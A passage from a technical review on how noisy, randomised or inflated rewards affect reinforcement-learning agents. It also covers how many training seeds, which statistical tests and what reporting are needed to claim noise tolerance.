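where Q₁ and Q₂ are the estimates and τ is a fixed temperature. If the better action's estimate is higher by 2 and τ = 1, the agent chooses it 88 per cent of the time. If all rewards shrink to 0.4 of their size, the difference falls to 0.8 and the agent chooses the better action only 69 per cent of the time. Smaller rewards therefore make this agent explore more, even if they contain no noise.

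The surrogate rewards in these tests changed scale during training. Wang and colleagues start with a confusion matrix for error-free rewards and improve it as data arrive. At a flip rate of 0.3, the first surrogate rewards average 0.4 per step, and the average rises towards 1 as the estimate improves. So the agent explores more at the start and less later, much as it would under an ordinary exploration schedule. Training on true rewards multiplied by a factor that rises from 0.4 to 1 would test this explanation.

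Wang and colleagues sometimes got better scores with an estimated confusion matrix than with the known one. Chen and colleagues repeated this comparison on CartPole with 50 seeds. The estimated matrix did better at noise rates of 0.1 (340 against 264) and 0.4 (252 against 228), while the known matrix did better at 0.2 and 0.3. Only the gap at 0.1 is about twice its standard error, so these runs show no consistent benefit from the errors in an estimated matrix.

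### Runs that would separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts the result of a different extra run:

| Explanation | Extra run | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| More exploration | True rewards, with an entropy bonus that makes actions as random as in the noisy run | The clean agent matches the noisy one |
| Smaller updates | True rewards, with a lower learning rate | The clean agent matches the noisy one |
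| Different reward scale | True rewards, multiplied by the factor by which the perturbation changes their average | The clean agent matches the noisy one |
| Poorly tuned baseline | Separate tuning for the clean and noisy agents, with equal effort | The gain disappears |
| Chance | Both conditions again, with new seeds | The gain disappears |

The entropy bonus is an imperfect test of exploration, because two agents can act equally randomly and still visit different states. For agents with a replay buffer, a better test is to train one agent on noisy rewards and have a second learn from the transitions it collects, with their true rewards. If the noise helped by leading the first agent to useful states, the second should benefit too. Agents often learn poorly from data that another agent collected, so the comparison needs a third agent that learns from data collected by an agent trained on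 true rewards.

PPO can't easily learn from another agent's data, so an experimenter could instead switch the noise off after the first fifth of training. If the whole gain remains, the noise must have produced it early in training, which exploration would explain better than a lasting change in the size of the updates.

### Adding noise on purpose to explore

Noise can improve exploration when the learning algorithm controls it. Osband and other colleagues developed this idea, known as randomised value functions, before their work on bsuite. In its simplest form, the agent repeats four steps:

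1. It keeps the rewards it has observed.
2. Before each episode, it adds a new random number to every stored reward.
3. It fits a value function to these altered rewards.
4. It follows the best actions under that value function for the whole episode.

The added noise averages out for actions the agent has tried often but not for those it has rarely tried. Suppose one action has averaged 0.5 over 100 tries and another 0.3 over 4 tries. If the noise added to each reward has a standard deviation of 1, the second action looks better in about 35 per cent of episodes, so the agent keeps testing it. If it still averages 0.3 after 100 tries, that share falls to 8 per cent. An untried action has no stored reward to alter, so the method also needs random starting estimates.

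The agent has to keep the same noise for a whole episode because some rewards lie at the end of a long series of correct moves. In a corridor with ten steps to the reward, an agent that picks left or right at random at each step goes straight to the reward once in 1,024 attempts on average. If a single draw of noise makes the far end look valuable, the Bellman equation passes that value back along the corridor, and the agent moves toward it at every step. Bootstrapped DQN also follows one value function for a whole episode, which helps explain its success on bsuite's deep sea task.

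Ishfaq and colleagues proposed a related method in 2021 that draws several sets of noise and uses the highest resulting value estimate, which favours actions the agent knows little about.

A noisy sensor doesn't offer the same benefit, because it adds an error to each reward only once, when the agent collects it, and that error stays in the data. If the first few rewards for a good action happen to be too low, the agent may stop trying it and never learn that it is good. Randomised value functions redraw the noise before every episode, so the agent may try the action again.

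### Escaping a safe but poor option

Extra noise can also help when one option is much more predictable than another. *Adaptive Symmetric Reward Noising for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a "Boring Areas Trap" in a test with two arms. Every agent eventually switched to the left arm, which gave zero reward, and never switched back.

Suppose a safe arm always gives a reward of 0, while a risky arm gives 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 5. A Q-learner with a learning rate of 0.1 always picks the arm with the higher estimate. Its estimate for the risky arm fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 1.1, so a run of low rewards will eventually push it below zero. The agent then switches to the safe arm, whose estimate stays at zero, and never pulls the risky arm again, so it can't correct its low estimate.

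The proposed remedy, ASRN, adds noise to the more predictable rewards. It estimates local variance from how much each reward changes the Q-function and adds the most noise where that variance is lowest. To match an area with a standard deviation of 5, for example, rewards with a standard deviation of 3 need added noise with a standard deviation of √(25 − 9) = 4. In the two-armed test, the noise makes the safe arm's estimate fluctuate too, and the agent returns to the risky arm when that estimate falls low enough.

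The idea came from an experiment with people. *Can Q-learning solve Multi Armed Bantids?* (2021) reports that participants in a game called "Farming on Mars" chose between an option with a larger immediate reward and one with a larger long-run reward, and that noisy rewards could improve their choices. The 2019 paper warns that too much noise can do harm, so ASRN sets the amount automatically.

*Can Q-learning solve Multi Armed Bantids?* argues that symmetric noise leaves an agent fully trained for the noise-free task because it doesn't change the long-term reward. The average rewards do stay the same, but an agent with a fixed learning rate would keep leaving a safe arm even when that arm is better. Occasional random pulls can also get an agent out of the trap, so a fair test of ASRN would compare it with a well-tuned exploration rate.

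Sensor noise could produce a similar gain by accident. Adding noise with σ = 5 to both arms raises the safe arm's standard deviation from 0 to 5 and the other arm's from 5 to 7.1, so the safe arm is no longer perfectly predictable.

### Training on different reward functions to find cooperation

In *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021) changed the reward function. Each training run used one altered function throughout, with no random errors from step to step.

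Their simplest example is the stag hunt, a game in which two players each choose to hunt a stag or a hare. Each gets 4 if both choose the stag and 1 if both choose the hare. A player who hunts the stag alone gets -10, while the other gets 3. Both matching outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning neither player can gain by switching alone.

If the other player chooses the stag with probability p, choosing the stag yields 14p − 10 on average and choosing the hare yields 2p + 1, so the stag is better only when p is above 11/12, or about 92 per cent. Tang and colleagues prove that two learners with random starting policies reach the cooperative outcome at most 16 per cent of the time with these payoffs, and at most 2 per cent of the time if the penalty is 100 instead of 10. In their tests, PPO rarely learned to cooperate, and did so less often as the penalty grew.

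Zero-mean noise wouldn't help here, because it leaves the average payoffs and the 92 per cent threshold unchanged. The researchers' method works as follows:

1. Draw several reward functions at random.
2. Train a separate pair of agents on each one.
3. Score every pair on the original rewards.
4. Train the best pair further on the original rewards.

If each payoff is a random number between -1 and 1, the probability that at least one of N pairs learns to cooperate is at least 1 − 0.6^N, or 99.4 per cent for ten pairs. Ten ordinary runs would succeed at most 82 per cent of the time with a penalty of 10 and at most 18 per cent with a penalty of 100.

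In larger games, Tang and colleagues changed how much particular events were rewarded or penalized, instead of changing individual payoffs. In Monster-Hunt, two agents on a small grid earn 5 each for catching a monster together, but an agent that meets it alone loses 2. Removing that penalty during training let the agents discover joint hunting, and the full method scored higher than all six methods it was compared with.

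They also tested Agar.io, an online game in which players grow by eating smaller cells. In the "aggressive" version, an agent loses no points when another player eats part of it. The scores are averages over three seeds:

| Training method | Standard version | Aggressive version |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel PPO runs on the original rewards | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| PPO with a bonus for unfamiliar states | 2.8 | 3.2 |
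| Best altered rewards | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| Best altered rewards, then the original ones | 4.3 | 8.9 |

In the standard version, training on altered rewards alone did no better than parallel runs on the original rewards, and the gain appeared only after further training on the original rewards. The method needs the original rewards both to choose the best pair and to finish its training, and someone with a faulty reward sensor doesn't have them.

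### Rewards that grow during training

In *Reward Inflation*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) improved scores without adding noise. They multiplied new rewards by a factor that grew by 2 per cent every 100,000 steps and left the rewards already in the replay buffer unchanged. The factor reached about 1.8 after 3 million steps.

A buffer of a million transitions then contains rewards whose scales differ by up to 22 per cent. The newer, larger rewards cause larger updates, so recent experience influences the agent more.

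The researchers trained SAC on eight MuJoCo tasks with ten seeds and scored it on the original rewards. Its average normalised score rose from 68.6 to 81.3, a gain of 18.5 per cent. Normalising sets the worst method on each task to 0 and the best to 100, so it can magnify small differences. The unnormalised score rose from 4,399 to 5,102 on Walker2d and from 15,241 to 15,607 on HalfCheetah, but fell from 4,763 to 4,346 on Ant. An inflation rate of 10 per cent lowered the average normalised score to 46.6, and shrinking the rewards by 2 per cent per 100,000 steps lowered it to 36.8.

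Extra runs help explain the gain from inflation. Raising the learning rate on the same schedule lowered the normalised score to 59.2, so larger updates alone don't explain the gain. Sampling recent transitions more often raised the score to 76.8, which achieved about two thirds of the gain. Lee and colleagues also found fewer inactive neurons in networks trained with inflation. But other methods reduced inactivity much further without consistently raising scores, so this finding is weak evidence that reduced inactivity caused the gain.

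Giving recent rewards more weight can also leave an agent pursuing a smaller reward. In a small grid world with a nearby goal worth 0.25 and a distant one worth 1, the agent ended up preferring the nearby goal in 19 per cent of ordinary Q-learning runs and in 94 per cent of runs with an inflation rate of 50 per cent. Reducing exploration more slowly lowered these shares to 0 and 59 per cent, respectively.

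Lee and colleagues then added Gaussian reward noise on four MuJoCo tasks, at a scale they give as "1.0σ". SAC did worse with noise whether or not its rewards grew, and the version with growing rewards stayed level with ordinary SAC or slightly ahead. They report this only as learning curves, so it is unclear how much performance fell.

In this test, it matters whether the code adds noise before or after multiplying the reward. If it adds the noise afterwards, the noise shrinks by about 45 per cent relative to the reward by the end of training, which would favour inflation. Adding the noise first keeps the ratio constant. The researchers describe the noise as environmental, which suggests that they added it first, and their released code should show which order they used.

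## How many runs a claim about tolerance needs

Training runs can differ widely even when only the random seed changes. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained TRPO on HalfCheetah ten times with identical settings, then averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two learning curves looked like those of different algorithms, with a p-value of 0.0016 (the probability of a difference at least this large if no real difference exists). If someone had labelled one group "clean" and the other "noisy", the difference would have looked like a clear effect of reward noise.

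Ten runs can form two groups of five in 126 ways, so one split doesn't show how often two groups of runs from the same agent falsely appear to differ. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) estimated this rate by repeatedly drawing two random groups from 42 runs of one DDPG agent on HalfCheetah. With five runs per group, a t-test at the 5 per cent level found a false difference slightly more than 5 per cent of the time, and a bootstrap test did so about 10 per cent of the time.

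### The power calculation

The formula for bandit pulls also works for training runs. If scores have a standard deviation s between seeds, detecting a loss of Δ with 80 per cent probability takes about

n = 15.7 × s² / Δ²

runs per condition. In four groups of DDPG runs that Colas and colleagues trained on HalfCheetah, s was between 20 and 38 per cent of the mean. At 30 per cent, detecting a 20 per cent loss takes 15.7 × 0.3² / 0.2² ≈ 35.3, or 36 runs with clean rewards and 36 with noisy ones.

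The table gives the smallest loss that an experiment would detect 80 per cent of the time at this spread. The normal approximation treats s as known, while a t-test estimates it from the same few runs.

| Runs per condition | Normal approximation | t-test |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 69% | 92% |
| 5 | 53% | 61% |
| 10 | 38% | 40% |
| 20 | 27% | 27% |
| 50 | 17% | 17% |

Simulations in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019) support the same conclusion. The paper recommends Welch's t-test, which allows the two conditions to have different spreads. The test detected a gap of two standard deviations, here a 60 per cent loss, 37 per cent of the time with three runs and 77 per cent with five. It detected a gap of one standard deviation 55 per cent of the time with ten runs and 86 per cent with twenty.

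The spread in scores between runs depends heavily on the task. In Henderson and colleagues' tests, PPO's scores varied by about 33 per cent of the mean on HalfCheetah and 5 per cent on Hopper, so detecting the same percentage loss would take about 40 times as many runs on HalfCheetah. A pilot experiment can measure the spread, but a small one often underestimates it. Colas and colleagues give an example in which an unlucky five-run pilot leads the experimenter to plan 7 runs when 17 are necessary. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs.

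*What Broke &amp; Why* (2026) applies the same formula to reinforcement learning for language models. If scores vary by 5 points between seeds, detecting a 2-point gain takes about 99 seeds per condition.

Extra test episodes can't replace extra training runs. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 30 per cent between trained agents and 30 per cent between episodes of one agent. With three agents, testing each on 1,000 episodes instead of 10 reduces the standard error of the mean score only from 18 to 17 per cent.

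Reusing the same seeds for the clean and noisy runs doesn't help much. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) trained an Atari agent twice with each of 100 seeds and found little correlation between the two sets of scores, because graphics processors introduce additional randomness. The statistical test should therefore treat clean and noisy runs with the same seed as independent rather than as matched pairs.

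### What the three-seed and fifty-seed studies can support

Most of Wang and colleagues' conditions used three seeds, which is enough to establish only near-total losses. If scores have a spread of 30 per cent across runs, PPO's collapse on Phoenix and Seaquest at ω = 0.7 is convincing. So is DQN's collapse on CartPole at a flip rate of 0.7, because dueling DQN and SARSA collapsed too. PPO's 71 per cent drop on Alien between ω = 0.1 and 0.3 is only suggestive, and the 26 per cent drop on Carnival could easily be chance. The large gain from estimated surrogate rewards on Carnival is probably real, but the gains of 23 per cent on Phoenix and 34 per cent on Ms. Pac-Man at ω = 0.1 are too small to be convincing without other evidence.

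Pooling results across games helps when each game has few seeds. Romoff and colleagues trained A2C with three seeds on each of six games, or 18 runs per condition, which is enough to detect an average loss of about 28 per cent. Their average losses of 65 per cent at σ = 0.2 and 94 per cent at σ = 0.4 are well above that limit, but the 30 per cent loss at σ = 0.1 is borderline. These conclusions apply only to the six-game average, and the evidence for single games remains weak. Their PPO tests used ten seeds, enough to support the finding of large losses on HalfCheetah at σ = 0.2 and 0.4 but not the 25 per cent loss at σ = 0.1.

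Chen and colleagues ran fifty seeds, enough to support much finer claims about binned noise. PPO's 28 per cent loss on HalfCheetah with 30 per cent of rewards moved and GDRC's large advantage at higher rates are both well supported. But the 3 per cent loss with a tenth of rewards moved is indistinguishable from no loss or from a loss of 10 per cent.

### Why "no significant difference" is not tolerance

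A test can fail to find a difference because the noise did no harm or because the experiment had too few runs. With three runs per condition, a spread of 30 per cent and identical average scores, the data would still be compatible with noise reducing the score by about 50 per cent.

Even with 20 seeds, the Gaussian tests leave the effect of noise uncertain. On HalfCheetah, PPO scored 2,453 with noise at σ = 2 and 2,621 on true rewards. If the clean score is as precise as the published uncertainty for the noisy runs, the difference has a standard error of about 330 points. The best estimate is that PPO retained 94 per cent of the gap between clean and random play, but the 90 per cent confidence interval runs from about 75 to 113 per cent, so the experiment rules out only losses above roughly a quarter.

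To claim tolerance, an experimenter has to show that the loss is smaller than a stated margin:

1. Before training, choose the largest loss that would still count as tolerance, such as 10 per cent of the gap between clean and random play.
2. Train both agents and calculate a 90 per cent confidence interval for the noisy score minus the clean score.
3. Claim tolerance if the whole interval lies above the negative margin. With a margin of 10 per cent, an interval from −7 to +4 per cent passes.
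4. If the interval extends below the negative margin but also includes zero, report the result as undecided.

If the true loss is at least as large as the margin, this procedure leads to a false claim of tolerance at most 5 per cent of the time. Full equivalence also rules out a large gain, so claiming it requires the interval to lie below the positive margin as well.

Showing that a loss is small usually takes more runs than detecting a large one. The table gives the runs per condition for an 80 per cent chance of passing, again with a spread of 30 per cent and the normal approximation:

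| Margin | Runs if the true loss is 0% | Runs if the true loss is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 112 | 446 |
| 20% | 28 | 50 |
| 30% | 13 | 18 |

A margin of 20 per cent is realistic for PPO on MuJoCo because a run takes less than half an hour. On Atari, each of Wang and colleagues' policies takes a day or two to train, so most researchers would have to pool results from several games.

### Averaging over tasks without hiding failures

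Agarwal and colleagues trained five Atari agents 100 times on each of 26 games, then drew smaller samples of those runs to see how published conclusions might change. The median over games, which researchers usually use to summarize scores, became reliable only with 50 to 100 runs per game. Agarwal and colleagues instead recommend the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of all runs and averages the rest, because it varies less from sample to sample.

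They also recommend bootstrap confidence intervals. A program draws runs with replacement from each game's results, recalculates the summary and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95 per cent of the recalculated values forms the interval. For a retained score, the program should redraw both the clean and the noisy runs, because both averages are uncertain. If runs have a spread of 30 per cent, a retained score of 80 per cent has a standard error of about 22 percentage points with three runs per condition and about 5 with fifty.

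Researchers give conflicting advice on the bootstrap. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends it for most comparisons, and a t-based interval when the distribution of scores allows it. In 2019, Colas and colleagues advised against bootstrap tests with fewer than 50 runs because they give too many false positives. The type of experiment explains much of the disagreement. Agarwal and colleagues pooled runs from many games, and their bootstrap intervals worked well with ten runs per game but were too narrow with three. Welch's test is safer for a single task with only a few seeds.

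Several published claims looked weaker when Agarwal and colleagues included this uncertainty. On six simulated control tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they were supposed to improve on. On Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels, some algorithms reported as improvements had only a 50 to 70 per cent chance of outscoring the algorithm they were compared with, given one run of each on a random game.

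The choice of test score mattered too. An Atari agent called CURL had a higher published median than an older agent, DER, but CURL's score came from its best evaluation instead of its last. When DER was also scored by its best evaluation, it did far better than CURL's published result. In a noise experiment, picking the best evaluation could favour the agent trained with noisy rewards, because a score that fluctuates more has higher peaks.

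More recent work has adopted some of these tools. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) averages each run over the last tenth of training, then reports interquartile means with intervals from 2,000 bootstrap samples.

However, the interquartile mean can hide failed runs, which is a serious weakness when measuring noise tolerance. If 5 of 20 runs fail completely and the other 15 match the clean agent, the mean retained score is 75 per cent, but the interquartile mean is 100 per cent because it discards all five failures. Agarwal and colleagues also recommend plotting the share of runs above each score, which would show the failures.

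A plain mean can also hide a loss on one task behind a gain on another. Retained scores of 130 per cent on Hopper and 70 per cent on Reacher average to 100 per cent. Agarwal and colleagues' "optimality gap" avoids this by averaging how far each score falls below a target, counting scores above the target as zero. With a target of 100 per cent, the shortfalls here are 0 and 30 per cent, so the gap is 15 per cent.

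### Counting wins over many settings

Chen and colleagues' 95 per cent rule for ties is too fine for the data they have in any one setting. Suppose two methods are equally good and their scores vary by 30 per cent between seeds. One would fall more than 5 per cent behind the other about 40 per cent of the time with 50 seeds each, and about 60 per cent of the time with 20.

A large gap in the total can still be informative. GDRC's 44 wins or ties out of 48 under binned noise are too many to attribute to chance, but its small lead under Gaussian and uniform noise is not strong evidence. The settings also share tasks and clean baselines, so the 48 settings provide less evidence than 48 independent experiments would.

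Testing each setting separately also raises the chance of a false positive. If noise had no effect anywhere, 48 independent tests at the 5 per cent level would produce at least one false positive 91 per cent of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 per cent by the number of tests, which here raises the runs needed per condition from 36 to about 77. Choosing one main comparison before training avoids most of these extra runs.

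### Whether noise widens the spread between seeds

The calculations so far assume that clean and noisy scores vary equally. There is little evidence on this, but noise probably widens the spread most near the point where learning begins to fail. If half the runs match the clean agent and half score no better than random play, the standard deviation is 50 per cent of the clean score. The spread shrinks again once every run fails.

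If noise raises the spread across runs from 30 to 60 per cent, detecting a 20 per cent loss takes 89 runs per condition instead of 36. A pilot should therefore include the noise level at which the experimenter expects learning to break down.

This pattern also affects the choice of statistical test. Some researchers prefer rank-based tests, such as Mann-Whitney, for scores that don't follow a bell curve. But when Colas and colleagues simulated scores that clustered around two values, with one condition's spread twice the other's, rank-based tests produced false positives more than 10 per cent of the time, even with many runs, and Welch's test was more reliable.

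When an experiment compares a clean agent with agents trained at several noise levels, the clean agent should get extra runs, because an error in its score affects every comparison. If scores vary by similar amounts across runs for all the agents, a good rule is to give the clean agent the number of runs each noisy agent gets, multiplied by the square root of the number of noise levels. With four noise levels, the clean agent would get twice as many runs as each noisy one.

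### Retuning at each noise level

Ordinary settings can affect scores as much as reward noise does. When Henderson and colleagues enlarged PPO's policy network on HalfCheetah from two layers of 64 units to layers of 400 and 300 units, the score fell from 2,201 to −1,180. Changing the activation function instead raised it to 2,971.

Keeping the clean agent's settings measures how well that agent tolerates noise. Retuning at each noise level instead measures what the algorithm can achieve when its user knows roughly how noisy the rewards are. The difference between the two results shows how much of the lost performance better settings can recover.

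The learning rate and batch size matter most, because they control how many noisy rewards the agent averages. If σ doubles, PPO needs four times the batch size to keep the noise in each update the same. With a fixed number of training steps, it then makes only a quarter as many updates. Lowering the learning rate also reduces the effect of noise but slows learning.

Tuning also creates a selection bias. Suppose an experimenter tries nine equally good settings with three seeds each, and scores vary by 30 per cent. The best of the nine will look about 26 per cent better than it is. If the experimenter tunes only the noisy agent and reports its tuning score, this bias alone could hide a substantial drop in performance. *Let's Play Again* (2019) warns of a similar bias when researchers choose which seeds to report.

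Agents trained with clean and noisy rewards should get the same range of settings and the same number of tuning runs, and then be tested on new seeds. If the best value lies at the edge of the range, the search should extend beyond it. Experimenters should also say whether they chose settings by true or perturbed reward, since someone with a faulty sensor would have only the perturbed reward.

Testing PPO's noise tolerance on one MuJoCo task takes 405 runs. Trying nine settings with five seeds each under five reward conditions (one clean and four noisy) takes 225 tuning runs, and 36 final runs per condition add 180. At the 26 minutes per run that Chen and colleagues report, one machine can finish them all in only about a week.

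### A reporting checklist

1. Give the formula for the perturbation, the definition of its noise rate or scale, and the average reward it produces. Include any random confusion matrices.
2. List all clipping and rescaling, say whether it happens before or after the noise, and confirm that the replay buffer stores each noisy reward unchanged.
3. Compare σ with the gap in reward per step between clean and random play.
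4. Report the true scores of the clean agent, random play and the uninformative-reward control alongside the noisy score.
5. State the number of training runs, the number of test episodes per run, and when testing took place. Include every run, and publish the individual scores.
6. Give a confidence interval for the retained score and the share of runs that failed.
7. Name the main comparison, the tolerance margin and the planned number of runs, all chosen before training.
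8. State how many comparisons the experiment made and how the analysis corrected for them.
9. Describe the tuning at each noise level, including the range of settings, the seeds and the score used to choose between them.
10. Release the code, settings, software versions and hardware details. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out, a repeat run need not match the original bit for bit, but readers should be able to trace how each result arose.
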